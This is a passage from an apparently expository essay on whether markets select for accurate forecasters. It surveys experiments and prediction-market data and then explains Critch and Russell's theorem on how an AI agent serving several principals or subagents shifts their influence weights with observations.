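Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested the hypothesis directly. Their subjects divided wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem. In its usual form, a host hides a prize behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host opens a different one, knowing it is empty. The contestant's door still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize, so the other closed door has a 2/3 chance, but many people think the two are equally likely.

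Most subjects in the main treatment formed severely biased beliefs and consumed too much, while a minority formed unbiased beliefs and consumed close to the optimal amount. Earlier theory had suggested that biased traders could survive if they invested more than their rivals. The biased subjects instead invested too little, so Kendall and Oprea conclude that the association between biased beliefs and overconsumption strongly supports the market selection hypothesis.

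A simple example shows how much saving matters. Suppose one ticket pays if the prize is behind the contestant's door, and another pays if it is behind the other closed door. Two people start with equal wealth and, every round, divide their savings between the tickets according to their own probabilities. The first knows the correct probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3, while the second believes each is 50%. The second person's relative entropy is 0.057 per round, so if both save 80% of their wealth, hers typically falls to 1/100 of the first person's after about 81 rounds. If the first person still saves 80%, the second could keep up by saving 84.7%, but if she saves only 70%, she falls to 1/100 in about 24 rounds.

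Luck could hide these differences in a short experiment. After ten rounds with equal saving, the person whose belief is 50% still has about a 21% chance of being ahead. Observing people's beliefs and saving is therefore more informative than waiting to see who goes broke.

The association may depend on the kind of mistake. The same weakness may cause someone to reason badly about the doors and to plan badly. Rosa's error was different, because her belief in a high return led her to save more. Kendall and Oprea's result is therefore stronger evidence about people who fail to solve a difficult problem than about people who are too optimistic.

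De Long and colleagues argued that overconfident traders can also survive, and even get rich, by holding more risky assets. In *Do investors trade too much?* (2015), da Gama Batista, Massaro and colleagues set up a laboratory market where the best plan was to buy the risky asset early and then stop trading. Their subjects kept trading, trying to buy low and sell high. Each order moved the price, which made frequent traders poorer. Subjects with a greater preference for risk traded more and finished with less wealth, because their frequent trading cancelled whatever they might have gained from holding the risky asset.

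### When better reasoners bet more

Accurate traders can improve a market's prices before they get rich if they already bet more than others. Suppose 100 people bet on the doors. Eighty believe the other closed door has a 50% chance, and 20 know it has a two-thirds chance. If the price is the average belief weighted by stakes, a ticket on that door costs 53.3 cents when everyone stakes the same amount. If each of the 20 stakes four times as much as each of the others, it costs 58.3 cents, which is closer to the correct value of 66.7 cents even though nobody has lost any money yet.

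This works only if people who are right know that they are. In *Confidence, Self-Selection and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2022) ran betting markets, auctions and committees with 15 tasks that psychologists use to demonstrate biases. They found that self-selection strongly reduced some errors and had no effect on others, depending largely on how well people could judge their own reasoning. In some tasks, confidence and performance were closely related, so people who were likely to be wrong held back. When people who are wrong feel just as confident as people who are right, the price in the example stays at 53.3 cents.

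Another way to select people is to make them pay to take part. Choo and Zhou (2021) used the red hat puzzle, in which each player sees the others' hats and must infer the colour of their own from how the others act. They assigned places in the game at random in one treatment and auctioned them in another. Players who won their places at auction departed from the correct reasoning significantly less often. However, the auction selected players by their willingness to pay, not by wealth they had built up through playing well.

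### Accurate prices among uninformed traders

Laboratory prices can also become accurate when traders' wealth resets every round. In *Information Aggregation in Arrow-Debreu Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran seven sessions with 12 subjects each. In every round, they split the subjects into three groups of four and randomly labelled each group X or O. Subjects saw the labels of the other two groups but not their own. They could trade four Arrow securities, one for each possible number of X groups from zero to three, and the correct one paid 100 units.

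Suppose the labels are X, X and O. Members of the X groups see one X and one O, so they think there are one or two X groups. Members of the O group see two X's, so they think there are two or three. If everybody relies only on what they see, the tickets on "one" and "two" both cost 50 units.

Members of the O group can now infer their own label from the market. If it were X, every trader would see two X's, and nobody would pay for the ticket on "one". Someone is paying for it, so their label must be O, and the answer is two. They can buy the ticket on "two" for 50 units and receive 100.

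When all three labels are X, each trader sees two X's and knows the answer is two or three. To work out which, a trader has to notice that nobody is bidding for the ticket on "one". The trader can then rule out having an O, so the answer is three.

In the early rounds, prices showed little sign of combining the traders' information. Once traders had gained experience, prices converged to the right values, about as well even when traders had to notice missing bids. But most traders still didn't know the number of X groups when Choo and colleagues asked them after trading, offering 200 units for a correct answer and charging 200 for a wrong one.

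There was some evidence that the traders in the O group's position learned first and moved prices towards the truth, but none that they earned a larger share of the gains. They also couldn't build up wealth from round to round, because each trader started every round with the same loan and tickets. Traders went bankrupt in 13% of cases but still had money to trade with in the next round.

Accurate prices are therefore poor evidence that selection has happened. Here, a few traders who reasoned well moved the price in five minutes, while their uninformed rivals stayed in the market.

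### What people lose by trading shares

People may make fewer such mistakes with their own money. *Framing Effects and the Market Selection Hypothesis* mentions the stronger incentives in real markets and traders' greater experience as possible reasons. But records of share trading suggest that many investors still do badly.

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Brad Barber and Terrance Odean (2000) examined 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year and the average household earned 16.4%, but the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At that rate, a heavy trader's account loses about 5.5% of its value relative to the market each year, and half in about 12 years.

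Before costs, households that traded frequently earned about the same returns as those that traded infrequently, so the frequent traders' main mistake was to think their trades were worth the cost. In the theorems, a bad forecaster's money goes to better forecasters, but much of what these households lost went to brokers and dealers.

Barber, Odean, Yi-Tsung Lee and Yu-Jane Liu later obtained the complete trading history of all investors in Taiwan. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009), they estimated that trading lowered individuals' combined returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equivalent to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Commissions and transaction taxes made up about two-thirds of the loss. But institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year from trading, so some of the money moved from individuals to institutions.

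Selection also requires skill to last, since luck that reverses the next year does not change who holds wealth in the long run. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), the same four economists used data from 1992 to 2006 to rank Taiwanese day traders by their returns in one year and track them through the next. The 500 with the best records earned 0.379% a day after fees, while those at the bottom lost 0.289% a day. Skill therefore persisted, but fewer than 1% of day traders could reliably make money after fees.

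### Why losses don't add up to selection

A group of traders can lose money every year and still hold a steady share of the wealth. One reason is that people can rarely borrow against their future wages as fully as the theorems assume, so a day trader who empties an account can refill it with next month's salary.

New traders also replace those who leave. Suppose half of the wealth in a market belongs to traders like the heaviest in the American data, who fall behind the rest by 5.5% a year. Every year, newcomers bring in 5% of the market's wealth, and half of them are also heavy traders. To keep the total fixed, everyone else withdraws money in proportion to their holdings. If x is the heavy traders' share this year, next year's share is

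0.95 · 0.945x / ( 1 − 0.055x ) + 0.025

The heavy traders' share falls to about 28% and then stays there. They lose money relative to the others every year, but newcomers replace what they lose. Without newcomers, the heavy traders' share would go to zero.

The records are also harder to interpret because some traders quit. A trader who quits after heavy losses may still own a house and a pension, so quitting doesn't mean losing everything. Someone who quits after a lucky year takes the winnings out of the market. The theorems are about shares of total consumption, but a brokerage account records neither the rest of a person's wealth nor how much of it the person spends.

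### A few traders set the price

Beliefs are easier to infer in prediction markets, where people trade tickets on elections, sports results and other events. Someone who spends 60 cents on a ticket that pays one dollar if an event happens, and keeps it until the outcome is known, probably thinks the event has more than a 60% chance. Researchers still don't know the true chance of a single election result, but over many events they can check how often tickets at each price paid out.

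*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) traces one explanation of accurate prices to the Iowa Electronic Markets, small academic markets in which people bet on elections. Only members of the University of Iowa could trade in the 1988 market, yet its prices were accurate. In 1992, Robert Forsythe and his co-authors proposed that the average trader had the usual biases, while a small group of active, unbiased traders set the price. Under this explanation, which economists call the marginal-trader hypothesis, prices can be accurate even if bad forecasters survive.

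The Iowa markets capped each trader's investment at $500. To see what happens with larger sums, Crane and Strumpf studied Kalshi, a regulated American exchange that began listing election contracts a month before the 2024 presidential election. People bought $338 million worth of tickets in that month. The table groups the buyers by how often they traded.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Profit per dollar traded, after fees |
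|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The traders who lost most per dollar had almost no weight in the price, as the marginal-trader hypothesis suggests. But selection within this market can't explain their small weight, because the market had existed for only a month. The heavy traders must have brought most of their money into the market.

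One election is also weak evidence of who forecasts well. On the two main contracts, people who traded once put about 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. If they paid about 57 cents for tickets on Donald Trump and 43 cents for tickets on Harris, roughly the average prices that month, they lost about 52% before fees when Trump won. If Harris had won, they would have gained about 69% and looked like the best forecasters in the table.

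Among people with more than 100 trades, about four-fifths of the volume came from traders who held positions on both sides of a contract. These traders paid fair prices on average. The others with more than 100 trades had mostly backed the winner, and Crane and Strumpf say one result isn't enough to tell whether their success was luck.

Better evidence that incentives matter comes from how people's politics affected their bets. Among people who traded only once, those from Republican areas put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican positions than those from Democratic areas. Crane and Strumpf found no difference among people with more than 100 trades when they weighted traders by the money they bet. A trader who always buys tickets on a favourite candidate, whatever the price, will lose money on average. The most active traders seem to have avoided this mistake, although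 the data can't show whether they learned to by losing money.

PredictIt, which let each trader put at most $850 into a contract, was less accurate about the 2024 presidential race than four markets with no such limit, though more accurate than three forecasting models based on polls. In 2016, registered Republicans on PredictIt had put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. A limit on stakes prevents a rich, well-informed trader from outweighing many small bettors, so one would expect these differences if money gives good forecasters their influence. But PredictIt also charged high fees, and its traders may have differed in other ways.

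Kalshi's contracts on 24 seats in the House of Representatives attracted only $236,000 in total, and a model based on polls was more accurate than the market. The contracts had traded for only six days, so the result is weak evidence that a market needs large stakes to be accurate.

### Who profits on Polymarket

Polymarket, a larger exchange, records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow individual wallets over time. But *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

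Profits are extremely concentrated. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analysed 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of all profits. About 40% of users made a profit, according to a summary of an interview with three of the researchers in Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026). In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) found that 68.7% of 1.54 million wallets had lost money, while the top 1% of all wallets had made 89.2% of the profits. Jia and Sun's top group is proportionally larger than Akey and colleagues', because 1% of all wallets equals at least 3% of the profitable ones.

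Luck alone could concentrate profits in a few wallets if some people bet far more than others, so concentrated profits don't show that money flows to excellent forecasters. According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the largest 1% of wallets account for 79.2% of the money traded. Suppose they stake that share of the total, and each wallet makes a single bet on a fair coin at even odds. Half of the large wallets win, and so do half of the small ones. The large winners are then 1% of all winners but take about 79% of the profits, without any skill. Real large wallets make many bets, so some of their luck averages out. Still, to tell skill from luck, we need to know whether the same wallets keep winning.

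Akey and colleagues found that performance persisted modestly from month to month, but they warn that this may reflect which traders stay in the sample rather than skill. Traders who quit after a bad month have no following month to compare with it.

With so many wallets, luck is also easy to mistake for skill. To select promising wallets, Jia and Sun require a record of at least 20 events with 65% or more correct. If the events were independent and priced at even odds, about 13% of traders with no skill would meet this standard by getting 13 or more out of 20 right. Jia and Sun also require profits and recent success, and say that passing all the tests still doesn't establish skill.

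Related bets also make it harder to tell skill from luck. Someone who wins ten bets on one candidate's victories in neighbouring states may have been right about only one thing. Jia and Sun used simulations to test a method for identifying skilled wallets. When the method treated related events as independent, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the wallets it selected had no skill. Accounting correctly for the relationships reduced that share to around half a percent.

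Roberto Gomez-Cram and three colleagues report the evidence most favourable to selection in a working paper on 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts earned profits persistently. These traders reacted to news as soon as it arrived, and their trades predicted later prices and final outcomes. The other accounts generated most of the trading, didn't make prices more accurate, and lost the money that the informed minority gained. The Jerusalem Post reports that the data covered 98,906 events, so these findings rest on far more outcomes than the Kalshi results do.

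### Forecasting well and trading well

Other researchers doubt that the traders who make money are better forecasters. In *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Della Vedova analysed 222 million trades and separated each trader's success in picking outcomes from the quality of the prices they obtained. Ordinary traders picked the correct outcome 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders picked it no more than half the time and earned $133 million. Traders' success in picking outcomes was almost unrelated to how good their prices were, and no type of trader picked correct outcomes more often than the prices implied.

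For example, if a person who is right 51.3% of the time pays an average of 53 cents for a one-dollar ticket, she loses an average of 1.7 cents per ticket. A program that offers to buy tickets at 49 cents and sell them at 51 earns 2 cents whenever it does both, without having to forecast the event. The proofs leave out this source of profit because every trader in them can buy and sell at the same price.

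Akey and colleagues also found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. But posting offers doesn't reliably make money. According to Investments & Wealth Review, the biggest losers post offers too. If news makes a ticket worth 80 cents, anyone still offering to sell at 51 cents will lose money to the first person who notices.

This risk may partly reconcile Della Vedova's results with Gomez-Cram's. A program that changes its offers as soon as news arrives trades on better information about the next minute's price, even if it doesn't forecast who will win. Della Vedova also compares types of traders, and an average for all automated traders could hide a few good forecasters. The disagreement matters for the hypothesis because, if speed explains most of the profits, wealth moves to fast traders whether or not their beliefs about events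 are accurate.

Good forecasters can also lose money by betting badly, as Liam did when he staked half his wealth on every toss. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) investigates why forecasters who are more accurate than the market can still lose and proves that accuracy and profit are equivalent under the right betting strategy.

To see how the strategy can matter, suppose ten unrelated events each have a 50% chance of happening. For nine of them, a ticket costs 51 cents, and Zoe puts the chance at 52%. For the tenth, a ticket costs 56 cents, and Zoe correctly puts the chance at 50%. The squared errors, in percentage points, add up to 9 · 1 + 36 = 45 for the market and 9 · 4 = 36 for Zoe, so she is more accurate.

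If Zoe bets one ticket on each event, she loses an average of 1 cent on each of the nine and gains 6 cents on the tenth. Overall, she loses 3 cents. She does better if the number of tickets equals the difference between her forecast and the price. She then buys one ticket on each of the nine events and sells six tickets on the tenth, for an average gain of 36 − 9 = 27 cents. With this rule,

expected profit = ½ · ( market's squared error − forecaster's squared error + squared differences between forecasts and prices )

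In Zoe's case, this is ½ · (45 − 36 + 45), or 27. Anyone who is more accurate than the market by this measure therefore has a positive expected profit, if there are no fees and their bets don't move the price. A person who bets the same amount on every opinion isn't guaranteed a positive expected profit, even if they are more accurate than the market.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* tested its strategy live with a trading agent based on Google's Gemini 3 model. The agent turned $200 into $360.67 on Kalshi in 26 trading days. That period is too short to rule out luck, and such small bets hardly affect prices.

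### From profits to shares of wealth

Even if Gomez-Cram is right that money flows to the better-informed accounts, their share of the market may not grow. He cites reports that trading on prediction markets increased 130-fold from 2024 to 2025. Suppose the money in the market grew by the same factor. If informed traders started with 30% of it, increased their money tenfold and deposited nothing more, they would end the year with 2.3% of the total. A market that attracts this many newcomers can remain full of bad forecasters even if those forecasters lose money quickly.

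To measure selection, researchers would need to know how much wealth each trader has outside the market, how much they consume, and how much new money they add. Experimenters can control all of this in a laboratory. They can also set the true probabilities and pay subjects to state their beliefs, which lets them check whether people behave as the theorems assume. But a session may have only ten rounds, and a small error in beliefs may take hundreds of rounds to matter.

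Trading records cover many years and large sums, but they come from markets where people earn wages outside the market, pay fees and can't bet on everything. If a day trader in Taiwan survives despite losing money, that is therefore consistent with the theorem for complete markets, and it suggests that the theorem's assumptions don't describe that trader's situation.

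## How influence shifts in an AI system that serves several sets of beliefs

In a market, traders who forecast well gain wealth and, with it, influence over prices. Influence can shift similarly inside a single decision-maker, without any exchange of money. Critch and Russell (2017) proved this in *Servant of Many Masters* for an agent that serves the interests of several people, companies or states, called its principals. The agent could be a robot, a company or a piece of software. The result also applies to an AI system modelled as a group of subagents, which are parts with their own beliefs and goals, if the subagents settle on a joint policy and each is treated as a principal.

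Principals who build an agent together have to decide how much weight it should give each of their interests. The economist John Harsanyi proposed multiplying each principal's utility by a fixed weight and maximising the expected value of the sum. This works if the principals have the same beliefs, but Critch and Russell show that principals with different beliefs may all prefer an agent whose weights change with what it observes.

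### Who gets the cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give one of them a whole cake or split it equally between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it chooses.

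If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 · 30 + 0.1 · 0 = 27, so both prefer this bet to splitting.

No fixed weights produce the bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The colour doesn't affect these scores, so the robot gives Bob the cake if r is below one-third, splits it if r is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives it to Alice if r is above two-thirds. At exactly one-third, splitting the cake and giving it to Bob score the same, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still get at most 20. The same is true of Bob at two-thirds. With any fixed weights, at least one of Alice and Bob therefore expects 20 or less.

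Now suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, and the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05, which are 90% and 10% of the total. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake is green, the robot gives it to Bob.

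Other starting weights lead to other bets:

| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.3% | Bob gets it | Bob gets it | 0 | 30 |
| 5.3% to 18.2% | Split | Bob gets it | 18 | 29 |
| 18.2% to 81.8% | Alice gets it | Bob gets it | 27 | 27 |
| 81.8% to 94.7% | Alice gets it | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 94.7% | Alice gets it | Alice gets it | 30 | 0 |

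Alice and Bob still have to bargain over the starting weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier paper on the same theorem, Critch (2017) points out that even a policy that completely ignores one side is Pareto optimal. Each side will also compare the deal with what it could get alone. If Alice could get 28 without Bob, she would reject the bet that gives each of them 27, and he would have to offer her a starting weight of at least 81.8%. At that weight, two policies tie for best, so Alice and Bob would also have to agree on how the robot chooses between them.

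### The theorem and its proof

A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on everything it has seen and done, possibly with some randomness. The principals must agree on which actions and observations are possible and on how many steps the agent will take. They can disagree about how the world works and want different outcomes.

For principals A and B, Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w, it always chooses the action that maximises

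w_A · p_A(h) · E_A[ U_A | h, action ] + w_B · p_B(h) · E_B[ U_B | h, action ]

where h is the history so far, p(h) is the probability the principal gave to the observations in it, and E[U] is the principal's expected utility, according to that principal's own updated beliefs. A principal's influence weight is w · p(h) as a share of the total. The probabilities take the agent's actions as given, so nobody gains influence by predicting what the agent itself will do.

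If Bob's weight is zero, the agent may waste things that only Bob wants. Such a policy is Pareto optimal under Critch's definition but not under Critch and Russell's stricter one, so the theorem's equivalence holds under the stricter definition only if both weights are positive.

The proof treats the principals as rival hypotheses. Before acting, the agent can choose at random between whole policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex shape. In the cake example, the rows of the table give the corners of that shape's outer edge. Every point on the edge maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, for some choice of weights.

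The next step uses a hidden coin that lands on side A with probability w_A and on side B otherwise. If it lands on A, the world works as Alice believes and the agent's score is Alice's utility. If it lands on B, Bob's beliefs and utility apply instead. A policy's expected score is then the weighted sum from the previous step, so a Pareto optimal policy is the best policy for a single decision problem, and it takes the best action after each history. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the coin landed on A, given the history h, is proportional to w_A · p_A(h), which gives the formula.

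The agent therefore acts as if it were unsure which principal was right, both about the world and about what to aim for. Critch calls the coin a fiction and notes that people often consider it a mistake to mix facts and values this way. But he suggests that someone implicitly balancing several outlooks might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question when the weights on those outlooks shifted.

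The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and no longer revise their own in response. If Alice learned that Bob had already seen the cake, she would probably change her forecast. Critch suggests that principals might trade some of their starting weight for information, but leaves this for later work.

### The same term as in the planner's equation

In complete markets, the planner's best division of consumption satisfies

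λᵢ · βᵢᵗ · pᵢ(h) · uᵢ′( cᵢ ) = η(h)

This equation follows from Critch and Russell's formula if the agent divides a fixed amount of consumption every period and each principal's utility is a discounted sum over the periods. Giving principal i slightly more consumption after history h raises the weighted total at a rate of wᵢ · βᵢᵗ · pᵢ(h) · uᵢ′(cᵢ). At the best division, this rate is the same for every principal, which is the planner's equation with w in place of λ.

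The likelihood term, pᵢ(h), is the same in both. For independent tosses, Blume and Easley write it as the product of the probabilities the trader gave to each result. Dora believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, so after 50 heads and 50 tails her term is 0.6⁵⁰ · 0.4⁵⁰. Suppose a robot divides goods between Dora and Ann, who believes the chance of heads is 50%. If the robot starts with equal weights and both women have logarithmic utility, it gives Dora 11.5% after those tosses, the same share she had in the market.

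The economists' theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, whereas Critch and Russell's holds for any finite number of steps, including the single decision about the cake. Their theorem also doesn't involve true probabilities. Influence moves to whoever gave a higher probability to what happened, even if that person was just lucky. Proving that someone loses all influence in the long run requires further assumptions, as it does in the market.

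Critch and Russell also allow almost any utility function. In the economists' model, marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even a trader with a small weight gets something. Suppose instead that the robot sees one toss a day and then divides a cake between Ann and Dora, who value cake as Alice and Bob do. It splits each cake until Dora's weight falls below one-third, which typically takes about 34 tosses. After 50 heads and 50 tails, her weight is still 11.5%, but she gets no cake. In other cases, a principal can lose nearly all influence and be no worse off, because the others happen to want the same outcome.

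Finally, influence differs from wealth in two ways. Liam lost his money by staking too much of it, and other traders fell behind by saving too little. A principal can't make either mistake, because the policy determines in advance how the weights will change after every observation. The size of a weight also depends on the units of utility. If Bob's utilities were doubled from 0, 20 and 30 to 0, 40 and 60, the robot would make the same choices with half his original weight.

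### When the principals want the same thing

If the principals agree about the world but have different goals, they always assign the same probability to what the agent observes, so their relative weights never change. The formula then reduces to Harsanyi's.

Suppose instead that they have the same utility function U but different beliefs. The formula then becomes

w_A · p_A(h) · E_A[ U | h, action ] + w_B · p_B(h) · E_B[ U | h, action ]

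which is proportional to the expected value of U under the single prior w_A · p_A + w_B · p_B. From the start, the agent acts like one Bayesian whose prior is the weighted average of the principals' priors. The influence weights are then that Bayesian's probabilities for the two models of the world.

For example, suppose that Ben and Eva both want a robot to guess as many coin tosses correctly as possible. Ben thinks the chance of heads is 70%, and Eva thinks it is 40%. With equal weights, the robot puts the chance at 55% and guesses heads. If the first two tosses land tails, Ben's weight falls to 20%. The robot then puts the chance of heads at 0.2 · 70% + 0.8 · 40% = 46% and guesses tails. Ben thinks this guess is a mistake, but the robot is still pursuing his goal.

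An observer who saw only the robot's guesses couldn't tell whether it served two people or one owner who was unsure about the coin. Similarly, if a system's subagents shared a goal, its behaviour wouldn't reveal that it had subagents. A shift in influence leaves someone worse off only if the subagents differ in both beliefs and goals.

### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind and tested it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a program in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong square.

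Their algorithm solves the single decision problem from the proof. The agent tracks the probability that it is in principal 1's world, which is also principal 1's influence weight. Before the agent moves, point-based value iteration estimates the best actions for a sample of 331 such probabilities, and the agent uses these results to choose its moves.

In the first test, every move succeeded. The agent headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Principal 2 had given each success a probability of 80%, so the ratio of principal 2's weight to principal 1's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value.

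In the second test, the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero permanently, and the agent headed for goal 2. If principal 1 had allowed for a 1% chance of slipping, the slip would have cut its weight relative to principal 2's by a factor of 20, and about 14 moves without a slip would have restored it.

Desai and colleagues also studied when the losing principal would be tempted to end the cooperation. At each step, they ran 100 simulations of what that principal, still trusting their own model, would expect to happen next. In the first test, principal 2 expected a good chance of success until the agent turned away from goal 2. In the second, principal 1 knew after the first slip that the agent would never reach goal 1.

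This is early work in a very simple setting, and the agent behaved as the theorem predicts. In the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), reviewers asked for more experiments and pointed out that the agent always knew its position, although the theorem also covers agents that can't fully observe the world. One reviewer objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent received its models in advance and didn't learn from rewards. Another doubted that people would accept a Pareto optimal policy they considered unfair, or that they could state their beliefs precisely enough.

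The cake example shows that a principal can gain by lying about its beliefs, although a reviewer suggested that the method prevents cheating because principals gain influence by providing models that fit the observations. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice falsely claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is 83%, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 36% instead of 10%, so the robot splits the cake. By her true beliefs, she now expects 0.9 · 30 + 0.1 · 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems a full theory would have to solve.

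*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which cites Desai and colleagues, considers principals who differ in patience. It concludes that combining their objectives consistently requires rewards that depend on the past as well as on the current situation. The planner's equation suggests why. If Ann and Dora have the same beliefs but discount factors of 0.95 and 0.97, Dora's weight relative to Ann's must grow by 2.1% every period, so the agent must track how long it has been running.

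### Betting with influence

Influence weights change in the same way as the wealth of Kelly bettors, because both follow Bayes's theorem, so one can describe the principals as betting their influence. With equal starting weights, the price of a bet on red is the average belief, 50%. Under the Kelly rule, Alice stakes (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%, of her influence on red, and Bob stakes 80% of his on green. If the cake is red, Alice wins 40 percentage points from Bob, and their weights become 90% and 10%, the same weights that Bayes's theorem gives. Both expect to gain from the bet. Alice, for example, believes her weight will rise from 50% to 82% on average.

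Smaller bets could leave both worse off. If each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, Alice's weight would rise to only 58% after red. The robot would then split the cake, and each would get 20 instead of an expected 27.

But it isn't obvious why a selfish principal would bet influence by the Kelly rule, which suits someone whose satisfaction depends on the logarithm of what they are betting. Influence usually matters only near certain thresholds. When the robot divides the cake, for example, Alice gets all of it whether her weight is 70% or 90%. A selfish principal would presumably ignore bets that can't cross a threshold and care a great deal about those that can, but the Kelly rule doesn't take thresholds into account. Perhaps the principals bet altruistically, since Kelly bets keep the policy Pareto optimal for the group.

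However, ordinary self-interest is enough to explain the bets. Suppose half a cake is worth x instead of 20. Each principal expects 27 from the bet, so both prefer it to splitting if x is below 27. With weights of 90% and 10%, the robot gives Alice the red cake if 0.9 · 30 is greater than x, which is the same condition. The robot therefore makes the bet exactly when both principals would selfishly choose it.

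Bob's remaining 10% reflects how little he cared, when they made the deal, about what would happen if the cake were red. He can't spend it as he could leftover money. Many changes in influence have no effect on what the agent does, and they do no harm. The theorem requires only that one can describe a Pareto optimal policy this way, and other descriptions may fit it equally well.

Whether both principals gain depends on what they would otherwise have agreed to. If Alice had a fixed weight of 70%, the robot would always give her the cake. If her weight started at 70% and changed with the evidence, she would expect 27 instead of 30. To avoid that loss, she would have to insist on a starting weight above 94.7%, and the robot would then give her the cake whatever its colour.

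The gains also exist only according to the principals' own beliefs. Whatever the true chance of red, the bet lowers the sum of their expected utilities from 40 to 30. It is better than splitting for Alice only if that chance is above two-thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one-third, so they can't both be right to accept it. Alice and Bob agree only because their forecasts conflict, like the townspeople in Blume and colleagues' Ithaca example. Blume and colleagues also prove that, in their model of an economy, an outcome that is Pareto optimal under the true probabilities never depends on an event that leaves everyone's resources unchanged. By that standard, the robot should ignore the cake's colour.

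## Which conditions for selection hold among subagents

The market theorems guarantee that inaccurate traders lose all their wealth, but only under conditions such as complete markets and equal patience. If similar conditions held inside an AI system, an inaccurate subagent would lose nearly all its influence. Few experiments have tested whether these conditions hold there, so the answer is mostly inferred from the economics.

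The answer also depends on the system's design. If the system uses influence weights, every observation changes them, whether or not the subagents wanted to bet on it. A designer could instead build an internal market, where subagents stake budgets on forecasts and the budgets determine their influence over decisions. A subagent's influence would then change only through the bets it chose to make.

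### Disagreements that nobody can settle

In some ways, betting on every event is easier inside an AI system than in a real market. Software can create a ticket on any event with very little computation and can force the losers to pay. But it still needs an observation to settle each bet. A system that takes one action can't observe what another action would have led to, so it has to cancel any bets about the alternative. Other questions concern the distant future or may have no observable answer.

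For example, suppose an AI system runs a lobster fishery and has two subagents with equal influence. The sales subagent wants to make money, and the welfare subagent wants to prevent suffering. Crews check a thousand traps a day, and each trap has a 50% chance of containing a lobster. The sales subagent knows this, but the welfare subagent puts the chance at 60%. The subagents also disagree about whether lobsters feel pain, which nothing the system observes will ever settle. The sales subagent puts the chance that they do at 20%, and the welfare subagent puts it at 80%.

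Before cooking each batch, the system decides whether to stun the lobsters. Stunning costs the sales subagent 10 units of utility. It is worth 100 units to the welfare subagent if lobsters feel pain, so the welfare subagent values it at 80. The system therefore stuns the lobsters if

80 · welfare subagent's weight > 10 · sales subagent's weight

This is true as long as the welfare subagent has more than a ninth of the influence. The table shows what typically happens, assuming half the traps contain a lobster.

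| Traps checked | Welfare subagent's influence | Does the system stun? | Average belief that lobsters feel pain, weighted by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| 50 | 26.5% | Yes | 36% |
| 100 | 11.5% | Yes | 27% |
| 150 | 4.5% | No | 23% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 730 million | No | 20% |

The system typically stops stunning after about 102 traps, a tenth of the way through the first day, although it has learned nothing about pain. Even if a scientist later proved that lobsters feel pain, the welfare subagent's influence relative to the sales subagent's would grow by a factor of only 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes up for the losses from 68 traps.

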